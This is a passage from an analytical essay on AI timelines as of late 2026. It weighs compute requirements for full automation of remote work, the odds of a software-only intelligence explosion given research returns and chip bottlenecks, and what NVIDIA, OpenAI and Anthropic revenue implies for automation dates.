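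The Direct Approach ties the compute requirement to how hard it is to tell a model's text from a person's. If half of o3's loss was irreducible, the improvement from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra means that an ideal judge would need about 45% more text to distinguish the model's writing from a person's. That is a tiny step toward the thousands of tokens in Epoch's staff poll, yet AI became far more useful over the same 19 months. The compute estimate that Barnett and Besiroglu called an upper bound therefore now looks like a loose one.

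### Gains that appear only at scale

Erdil warns that many innovations work only at large scale. If he is right, the sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency comes partly from growing compute, and it will shrink when compute growth slows.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the effect but expects it to be small in practice. Its size depends on how a company measures its progress. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 1e26 FLOP, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant scale would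 be 2.5-fold.

The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. It would be much larger for an algorithm discovered at 1e22 FLOP and evaluated years later at 1e25. Davidson guesses that AI companies make these comparisons every few months and asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

Kaplan's disclosure weakens one version of Erdil's warning. Anthropic kept advancing the frontier while most of its training runs stayed below 1e26 FLOP, so rapid algorithmic progress doesn't seem to require ever larger runs. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Even if progress doesn't require larger training runs, it could still slow if a company's total stock of chips stopped growing.

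### Weighing partial successes

A prior that changes only when training runs fail to produce full automation treats a model that completes months of software work the same as one that can barely write a sentence. A better update asks how likely the observed abilities would be under each possible requirement. For two candidate values, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of 1e28 over 1e36 = prior odds × P(observations if R = 1e28) / P(observations if R = 1e36)

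Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI's successes in software and mathematics had an 80% chance of appearing by now if full automation requires 1e28 eFLOP, and a 20% chance if it requires 1e36. The successes favor the lower requirement by 4 to 1. But AI is still poor at choosing research directions and at learning unfamiliar work. If the forecaster gives these failures a 30% chance under the lower requirement and a 60% chance under the higher one, the failures favor the higher requirement by 2 to 1. Together, the successes and failures favor 1e28 by 2 to 1.

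The next table applies such ratios to a log-uniform prior from 1e27 to 1e41, so the probability changes by the same factor with each OOM. The dates assume that training runs use 1e27 eFLOP at the start of 2027 and grow, as in the earlier illustration, by 1.1 OOMs a year until 2030 and 0.4 afterwards.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if R = 1e28 than if R = 1e36 | Median requirement | Chance that the next OOM is enough | Median date |
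|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1e36 | 4% | 2044 |
| 1 | 1e34 | 7% | 2039 |
| 2 | 1e32 | 12% | 2034 |
| 4 | 1e30.5 | 17% | 2030 |
| 10 | 1e29.3 | 25% | 2029 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how sensitive the method is. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 give dates ten years apart, and no forecaster could defend a judgment of this kind to within a factor of two.

On one reading of the evidence, the high anchors have become implausible. Models trained with around 1e26 FLOP, perhaps 100 human lifetimes of computation, can now do work that takes skilled people months. If full automation required 1e40 eFLOP, the remaining tasks would need about ten trillion times more training than these models received. Davidson earlier estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need only 4 OOMs more effective compute than AI that can readily do 20% of them. If 1e27 eFLOP was enough for the first 20%,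 doing all the tasks would take 1e31. GATE's wider gap of 6 OOMs, from the same starting point, gives 1e33. On the path used in the table, effective compute would reach 1e31 in late 2031 and 1e33 in late 2036.

Older extrapolations from partial successes have already underestimated what AI can do with a given amount of compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* derived the rule in its title from METR's time horizons and calculated that AI would need about 1e35 FLOP to complete tasks that take a person 100 years. At 2,000 working hours per year, the rule gives a task length of only six minutes at 1e26 FLOP and about half an hour at 1e27. METR's result for Mythos was 3.1 hours, at a stricter success rate than the rule assumed. The rule describes the algorithms of its time, and the improvement since then is worth at least an order of magnitude of compute.

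The other reading is that AI's successes so far are no evidence of how much compute the hardest tasks need. Software and mathematics have plentiful data and answers that a program can check. AI could master both at 1e27 eFLOP whether the last few percent of remote work needed 1e28 or 1e38, just as mastering chess showed little about how much compute learning language would take. If so, the successes are equally likely under every requirement, and the forecaster should not revise the estimate because of them.

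This is a fair warning against treating progress in software as progress in everything. Taken strictly, however, it sets the ratio at 1, which gives a date of 2039 in the table. To reach Erdil's date on the same path, the forecaster must also believe that AI's failures count for more than its successes. That was easier to argue in early 2025, when Claude was stuck in a cave in *Pokémon Red*, than at the end of 2026. The reading also weakens each time AI does something skeptics had listed as hard, as happened with mathematics.

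A ratio somewhat above 1 therefore seems more reasonable than one below 1, but this falls well short of ruling out the high anchors. Even a ratio of 4 only lowers the probability of a requirement above 1e37 from 29% to 10%. In March 2026, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the view that strong quantitative signs no longer ruled out an early date. The evidence on compute supports his view, but it doesn't rule out a late date either.

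To narrow the range further, forecasters would have to name hard tasks in advance and predict how much AI should improve at each one per OOM if the compute requirement is low, and how much if it is high. They have a poor record at such predictions so far. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

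## Whether AI research can accelerate itself without much more compute

Better algorithms count toward effective compute, so even a very high compute requirement would not delay automation for long if AI could improve its own software fast enough. Many forecasts of automation within a few years rely on such a speedup. Erdil thinks this speedup is unlikely, mainly because he expects AI researchers to run short of real-world data and chips for experiments.

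### The feedback loop

If AI took over all the work of AI researchers, it would find more efficient algorithms, so the same chips could run more automated researchers, and perhaps smarter ones. This larger workforce would then find further improvements. A software-only singularity is runaway progress of this kind while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed. In April 2025 Besiroglu guessed that the cost of running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had fallen about a hundredfold. After another hundredfold gain, chips that had supported 1,000 automated researchers could support 100,000.

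Discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out, which works against the loop. In GATE's formula for algorithms, φ measures this effect and λ measures how much extra research effort adds. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the research workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, S, so the growth rate of efficiency changes in proportion to S^(λ − φ). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than φ. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research:

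r = λ / φ

Each doubling of research labor eventually produces r doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. The larger workforce then produces more than one further doubling of efficiency if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table is an illustration that assumes λ = 1. Its first doubling takes five months, which is close to the pace of the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues measured. The table leaves out any jump in speed when AI takes over from human researchers.

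| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency | Gain needed before progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 22 years | Never happens |
| 1 | The same | 4 years | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.6 years | A millionfold |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.4 years | About 130-fold |

A value slightly above 1 is therefore not enough for a dramatic acceleration, which also requires algorithms with enough room for improvement. At 1.2, efficiency would have to improve a millionfold before progress became ten times faster, and that is 100 times the total gain that GATE allows.

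### Estimates of the returns

Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Anson Ho estimated these returns from the history of software for solving optimization and logic problems, computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Besiroglu told Patel that the results were ambiguous, since they fitted either accelerating progress or ordinary exponential growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, read the same work as showing that r could be above 1, though on imperfect evidence that varied by field.

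Newer estimates give more support to acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. It concludes that the feedback loop would probably not stop as discoveries become harder to make, though it warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

Researchers' everyday experience suggests lower returns. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet these much better tools had only kept progress roughly steady. Anthropic's research staff had also grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up the company's progress, according to Wiblin. These examples show that discoveries get harder, but not exactly how much harder.

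Besiroglu pointed out that his estimates hold only if progress depends on research effort alone. Researchers' computers also improved enormously over the same decades. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the estimates overstate the effect of research effort, and AI research would accelerate itself less on a fixed stock of chips.

### The case that chips would hold research back

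AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Besiroglu gave Patel several reasons to think the need for chips limits progress. Traditional software improved by about 30% a year, close to the rate for hardware, and AI algorithms did the same until the deep-learning era, when both sped up together. Innovations tend to come from labs with many chips rather than universities. Some of the most important innovations were ways of using chips better. The transformer, the design behind most language models, lets a computer do more of its work in parallel, and FlashAttention speeds up one of the transformer's main operations.

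Patel doubted that the shared trend showed cause and effect. OpenAI, for example, had overtaken Google DeepMind despite starting with much less compute. Erdil replied that when research needs both good ideas and chips, a shortage of either can hold it back. A badly run lab can waste its chips, but a well-run lab can't achieve much with too few, just as an excellent general can't with 100 soldiers. He thought the important question was how many orders of magnitude software could improve before chips became the limit. His reply explains how a lab with less compute can overtake one with more, but it doesn't show where the limit lies. The shared trend is also weak evidence that more chips cause faster progress, because companies buy more chips when their research is going well.

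Inputs other than chips could also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, compute for experiments, compute for training, and data as inputs that could each weaken the loop. Human labor matters because researchers do much more than write code. Erdil expects messy details of the workplace to make AI research about as hard to automate as other remote work.

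*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this obstacle by treating research as many tasks that complement each other. Better software can both get more AI labor from the same chips and reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stayed fixed, extra AI labor would hit the same limit as in GATE, where unlimited labor on half of all tasks raises output only a few times over. The loop therefore depends on AI acquiring new research skills as well as running more efficiently. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop an AI that had all the skills.

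Erdil acknowledged that his arguments were "not very strong", and thought a software-only singularity about as likely as not if they failed. He put the overall chance of one within the next decade at about 10%, counting it as a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress that lasts at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles. Together, these estimates imply no more than about a 20% chance that his arguments fail, which is low for arguments he considered weak.

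The limit on compute in his forecast is fairly loose. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the world's available compute was tripling every year, so it took more than seven months to double. The tenfold speedup is harder to achieve. Besiroglu thought a software-only singularity would be much more likely if AGI arrived by 2027, because there would have been little time to add chips and most of the progress would have had to come from software.

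### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Patel argued that better software can make up for a shortage of chips, because it reduces the compute that each research experiment needs. A company that once needed a huge cluster to train a model like GPT-4 can later do it with a fraction of the chips, so it can run many more such experiments at once.

More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments of a fixed quality on the same chips, but not more experiments on models close to the best available, because the best models improve too. Suppose a company's research chips can support three training runs as large as its biggest one. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same chips still support only three runs of that size, although each produces a better model. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithmic progress likewise leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged.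 AI could still get around the limit by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests more accurately than people do.

According to Patel, Kokotajlo informally asked researchers how much they would slow down with one-thirtieth of their compute, and they said they would still make about a third of their usual progress. Kokotajlo chose one-thirtieth because he expects AIs doing research to work about 30 times faster than people. With a fixed stock of chips, each AI would then have one-thirtieth as much compute for the amount of thinking a person does in an hour. If that thinking still produced a third of the usual progress, each AI would make ten times as much progress per day as a person (30 × 1/3), which is the acceleration Erdil considers unlikely.

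The survey also gives a rough estimate of how strongly progress depends on compute. If progress is proportional to compute raised to the power γ, then 30^(−γ) = 1/3, so γ is about 0.32. With λ = 1 and constant returns to labor and compute together, labor's exponent is 0.68. The loop would then keep accelerating only if r were above 1/0.68, or about 1.5, rather than above 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates lie on both sides of that higher threshold.

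Erdil objected that researchers can only imagine losing their own chips, in which case they would still benefit from discoveries made by colleagues and competitors with plenty of compute. Nobody has seen what would happen if the whole industry had 30 times less compute, so the researchers' answers probably understate how much it matters.

### Two models of the same labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for a fixed supply of compute, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how much researchers can contribute, however many there are. Progress could then accelerate only if discoveries got easier over time. Whitfill and Wu find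 that implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. In their simpler model, the inputs are labor and raw compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, companies increased their compute per employee so much that labor's share of costs fell. This gives a σ of about 2.6, which would make a software-only singularity plausible.

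Their other model uses the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries because the models kept growing. Labor's share of the cost fell, which suggests that companies could not easily replace experiments with more researchers. This model gives a σ of about zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without more experiments.

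Both results rest on only 27 observations and a rough assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that the estimate of zero could be badly wrong. Greenblatt believes labs use more compute for experiments than for training. The estimate of 2.6 is also questionable, because it should not have changed so much when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of training runs.

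The later work has not resolved the conflict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

### More work or faster progress

By 2026, AI companies had data on what happens when AI does a large part of their research. Most of this data is about the amount of work done.

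OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) put the figure at 5.7 for each researcher by October. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

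Success also varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, and people had supplied the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to find key insights about pretraining.

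Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real lab. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave a frontier model an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. This gap is a good reason not to assume that benchmark horizons describe a researcher's job. But researchers may give AI vague or impossible tasks that no benchmark would include, which would lower Naam's estimate. A lab can also gain a lot from agents that often fail if their work is quick to check.

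Anthropic's figures show how a large increase in work can produce a much smaller increase in progress. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thought that both this figure and the fourfold gain its staff reported in the internal survey overstated the increase in productivity.

A principle from computing called Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. If a company makes a share p of its work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

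1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and becomes eight times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would make research only 1.7 times faster, because the remaining work would take as long as before. Anthropic encountered this bottleneck when people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

Judgment may be a more lasting limit. Anthropic looked at moments when its researchers had chosen badly and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

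Compute also remained scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, but OpenAI noted that its compute supply had also grown.

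### Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic

METR came closest to measuring progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with access to internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

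Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If progress ran 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

In April 2025, Erdil told Patel that he was skeptical of claims that AI had sped up research much, because he could not see a speedup in the data. Nineteen months later, METR did see one, which is important evidence against one of Erdil's reasons for doubt. Wiblin had read the earlier figures differently in July, when progress seemed to have returned to its old pace after a jump with Mythos. He suspected that the jump came from training an unusually large model.

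The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It mostly covers tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

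Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that the speedup was less than a factor of two. In a private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible.

### What would decide the matter

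A twofold speedup in AI research could reflect either a one-time gain or a self-sustaining loop. In the first case, useful assistants raise the pace once, and then chips and human judgment limit further gains. In the second, the pace keeps rising as software improves, even with a fixed stock of chips. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has worked with a fixed stock, because both have kept adding compute.

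A company could test this by giving a research team a fixed amount of compute for a year and upgrading its AI agents with each new model. It would measure gains in algorithmic efficiency at a constant scale of training, so that growing models did not distort the result. If efficiency doubled faster with each generation of agents, AI research could accelerate itself without more chips. If gains jumped when the agents arrived and then slowed, Erdil would be right about the compute bottleneck.

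Besiroglu told Patel that some labs already give their pretraining teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he wished they would publish the results. He doubted that even those results would settle much, because no lab gives a team vast amounts of labor and hardly any chips. AI agents make such an imbalance much easier to create than it was in 2025.

Without an experiment, the best evidence would be another measurement like METR's. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year. If progress there reached four or five times its old pace by late 2027 while compute grew no faster than before, Erdil's 10% would look much too low. If the pace were still close to double despite far more capable agents, that would be good evidence that something other than research labor had become the limit.

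## What AI revenue and economic data say about the distance to full automation

If AI companies are speeding up their own research, they should eventually have more to sell. In April 2025 Erdil drew three possible curves for NVIDIA's revenue, and by late 2026 the curves were far enough apart to check against the company's reported revenue.

### NVIDIA's sales and the three curves

All three curves start from sales of roughly $100 billion in 2024. By September 2026, yearly sales would be about $460 billion on the exponential curve, $275 billion on the linear curve, and $310 billion on the curve Erdil preferred, where growth slows by 30% with each doubling.

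NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of this, or $430 billion annualized. Sales have therefore stayed close to the exponential curve and are about 40% above the curve Erdil preferred.

NVIDIA's quarterly revenue no longer follows the linear trend he saw in 2025. On that trend, it would have grown by $20 billion in the year to October 2026, but it grew by $59 billion.

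Revenue growth may still slow. NVIDIA expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That is about 0.8 doublings a year, compared with slightly more than one over the past year. Allowing for the time between the two periods, the growth rate would be falling by about 25% per doubling, which is close to Erdil's 30%.

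secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts NVIDIA's revenue forecast for the next quarter at $130 billion, but that quarter has an extra week. Without it, revenue would be about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the quarter before. However, NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it was preparing for much higher sales.

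### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

NVIDIA's accounts show what companies spend to build and run AI. The best figures for what customers pay to use it come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both usually quote run-rate revenue, which is roughly one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | |
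| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | |
| August 2026 | | over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | |
| End of November 2026 | | about $50 billion |

The first two Anthropic figures come from Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the July figure comes from The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, took the October figure from Anthropic's IPO filing and calculated the September figure. Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's August figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that OpenAI's run rate had been flat for two months and was about 20% below plan.

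Run rates are a loose measure of revenue. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion. Soon afterwards, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cited reports that the run rate was nearing $50 billion and that OpenAI expected it to reach $70 billion only by the end of the year.

Anthropic and OpenAI also calculate the figure differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve months of subscription fees. OpenAI combines its subscription income with a projection of a year's usage, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

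Actual revenue is a firmer basis for comparison. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second quarter and twelve times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Their combined revenue was $27 billion, or $108 billion at a yearly rate, compared with $131 billion for their latest run rates combined.

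In November 2023, Erdil thought that in ten years a leading AI company might earn $30 billion a year. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Growth has nevertheless slowed. Anthropic's run rate grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026 but only 1.7-fold in the next five. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the 14% rise in October fits that forecast. But Anthropic warned investors that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

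### The years left to $20 trillion

Erdil's threshold for full automation of remote work is $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what people earn for such work worldwide. NVIDIA's data-center sales would now have to double 5.5 times to reach it, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to double 7.5 times. Dividing the result of the earlier formula for a gradual slowdown by the current growth rate, in doublings a year, gives the number of years left. This rate is 1.07 for NVIDIA and about 2.3 for the two AI companies, based on their growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. The table compares the resulting dates with those from NVIDIA's 2024 sales.

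| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | From NVIDIA's 2024 sales | From NVIDIA's latest data-center sales | From OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 10% | 2036 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 20% | 2045 | 2037 | 2035 |
| 30% | 2065 | 2043 | 2044 |

NVIDIA's sales have doubled twice without their growth slowing, so they have not followed Erdil's 30% rule so far. This rules out his preferred curve as he drew it, but not his 2045 date, which he reached partly by other means. If the slowdown starts now, the same rule gives 2043.

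They should still make an early date more likely for anyone who uses Erdil's method. He gave a 30% chance of full remote automation by 2035. On the 2024 figures, NVIDIA could reach $20 trillion by then only if its growth rate fell by less than about 8% per doubling. From its current level, it could still reach $20 trillion by then if its growth rate fell by about 15% per doubling.

The last column depends on a single quarter of very fast growth, and OpenAI's run rate stopped rising soon afterwards. If the two companies' revenue is now doubling only once a year, the dates in that column would range from 2034 with no further slowdown to 2065 with a 30% slowdown. NVIDIA's longer record is a better basis for extrapolation, though it measures AI less directly.

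### Besiroglu's two thresholds

In April 2025, Patel asked his guests what would convince them that they were wrong about how much was still missing from AI. Besiroglu mentioned, among other things, much higher revenue at OpenAI. He said that revenue of $100 billion, which he gave perhaps a 40% chance, would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would change it "quite a lot".

OpenAI's revenue run rate is half the lower threshold and a tenth of the higher one. Anthropic's is closer to both. The companies' combined run rate has passed $100 billion and would pass $500 billion in late 2028 if it doubled every year.

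Besiroglu spoke only of OpenAI, but a competitor's revenue should count equally as evidence. He also gave no deadline, which matters more. Revenue of $500 billion in 2028 would fit the exponential curve, whereas the same revenue in 2040 would suggest AI had become a large industry without coming close to replacing remote workers. So far, revenue has passed only the threshold he said he would learn little from.

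### Revenue per chip

In 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry's revenue was about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent and said he would not be surprised if this figure fell by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, there were about 30 million by the end of September. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would then be $3,600 a year per H100 equivalent. This is a minimum, since it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and the rest of the industry earn from AI. For the average to have stayed at $10,000, the whole industry would have to earn $300 billion a year, almost two-thirds of it at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. That is possible, but those companies' AI revenue is hard to separate from their ordinary cloud and advertising sales.

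The trend in AI revenue within 2026 is clearer than its level. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew ninefold in ten months, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly doubled. Anthropic may have rented a larger share of those chips, which would explain part of the difference. But the price of renting an H100 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, so customers were willing to pay more for the same computing power. Erdil's observation that revenue grows only as fast as the supply of chips probably no longer holds.

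Revenue per chip also determines how many chips the $20 trillion threshold would require. At $10,000 in revenue per chip, it would take 2 billion H100 equivalents, almost 70 times the stock in September 2026. At $50,000, it would take 400 million, or 13 times the stock. If AI becomes more useful per chip, revenue can grow much faster than computing power.

### What revenue leaves out

AI revenue can rise because of high prices as well as because AI does more work. NVIDIA keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so a product that costs $25 to make sells for about $100. If competition forced this margin down to 50%, the same product would sell for about $50, and NVIDIA would earn half as much revenue from the same number of chips.

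Some cloud revenue also comes from the sellers' own investments. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that Anthropic spends some of the money they invest on their cloud services, which makes the underlying demand for those services hard to judge. NVIDIA's sales are one step further from the final customer, because companies buy chips in the hope of earning revenue later.

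Revenue from users has kept up with spending on chips, however, so hype alone doesn't explain the growth. In 2024 NVIDIA's AI chip sales were about four times the AI industry's revenue, and in the third quarter of 2026 they were about four times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone. The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 also rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year.

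Revenue can also understate what AI does, because customers keep much of the benefit when a service is cheap. Redwood Research puts the cost of successful AI runs on software tasks at 3% of the cost of human labor. If that ratio held for everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell, their $108 billion in revenue would pay for work that would cost $3.6 trillion if people did it. That is 18% of Erdil's threshold and would leave 2.5 doublings to go instead of 7.5.

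The true figure must be far lower, because much of what people ask AI to do is work they would never have paid anyone for. Where AI replaces paid work, it should eventually affect output and employment.

### Output and jobs

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect is small partly because most of the money goes to imports. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the extra spending that came with higher share prices. Both figures measure the effects of investing in AI, so an economy could get the same boost from building data centers that turned out to be useless. The effects of automation should appear in productivity data, where Furman considered the signs of a gain "debatable and not large".

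In March 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that US output in 2030 would be about 5% lower without AI. Furman estimates that the effect in late 2026 is about an eighth of that and has come mainly from the investment boom. To reach Erdil's figure, the effect would have to double three times in four years, and the use of AI would have to replace construction as its main source.

The clearest hint that AI is affecting jobs comes from studies of young workers, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported a similar but weaker pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October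 2026). Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations had not discernibly fallen.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market was at least part of the cause. The same may be true of the declines in the other two studies, although a weak job market doesn't explain why exposed jobs did worse in France and the United States. AI has probably reduced the demand for beginners in some occupations, but none of the three studies shows it replacing workers across whole occupations, as it would if full automation were well under way.

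### Why small effects fit both early and late dates

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of world output. Hanson would take this as a sign that human-level AI is far away. But a quantity that doubles every year is small for most of its history. If the two companies' revenue doubled annually, it would reach $20 trillion in 2034.

Suppose instead that growth starts at one doubling a year and slows by 30% with each doubling, so that revenue reaches $20 trillion in about 2065. By the third quarter of 2028, revenue would be about $430 billion on the fast path and $310 billion on the slow one, both less than half a percent of world output. By 2030 the figures would be $1.7 trillion and $600 billion, a difference of only about 1% of world output, which an ordinary recession could hide.

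Output is an even slower signal, because the tasks that AI still can't do hold it back. Software could become very cheap without much change in output if companies still needed people to decide what to build, persuade customers and deal with regulators. Output would rise steeply once AI could do those tasks too, but the effects would stay small if it never learned to do them.

Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence against full automation in the 2030s. They are not evidence for it either, and forecasters who expect a late surge need an earlier indicator that could prove them wrong. Revenue is a better indicator than output or employment because it already differs by 40% between the fast and slow paths in 2028, when full automation would be about six years away on the fast path and more than 35 years away on the slow one.

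## Whether AI revenue can pay for compute growth through the 2030s

Revenue also pays for the chips that train and run the next models. Compute has grown mainly through higher spending, so if spending can no longer grow faster than the economy, a tenfold increase in compute will take about six years instead of the recent two or so.

### How fast spending would have to grow

According to Wiblin, the world's available compute triples every year, while the price of a given amount of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade. To keep tripling their purchases, companies would have to multiply their spending by 3 × 0.7, or 2.1, every year. Wiblin put AI investment by the large cloud companies at about $600 billion in 2026. As an illustration, growth at that rate would give:

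$0.6 trillion × 2.1⁵ ≈ $24.5 trillion in 2031

This is more than the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates people earn from all remote work, and about a fifth of current world output. Milder assumptions delay the problem only slightly. At 70% annual growth, the rate used in the earlier calculation for matching the world's brains, spending would pass $20 trillion in 2033.

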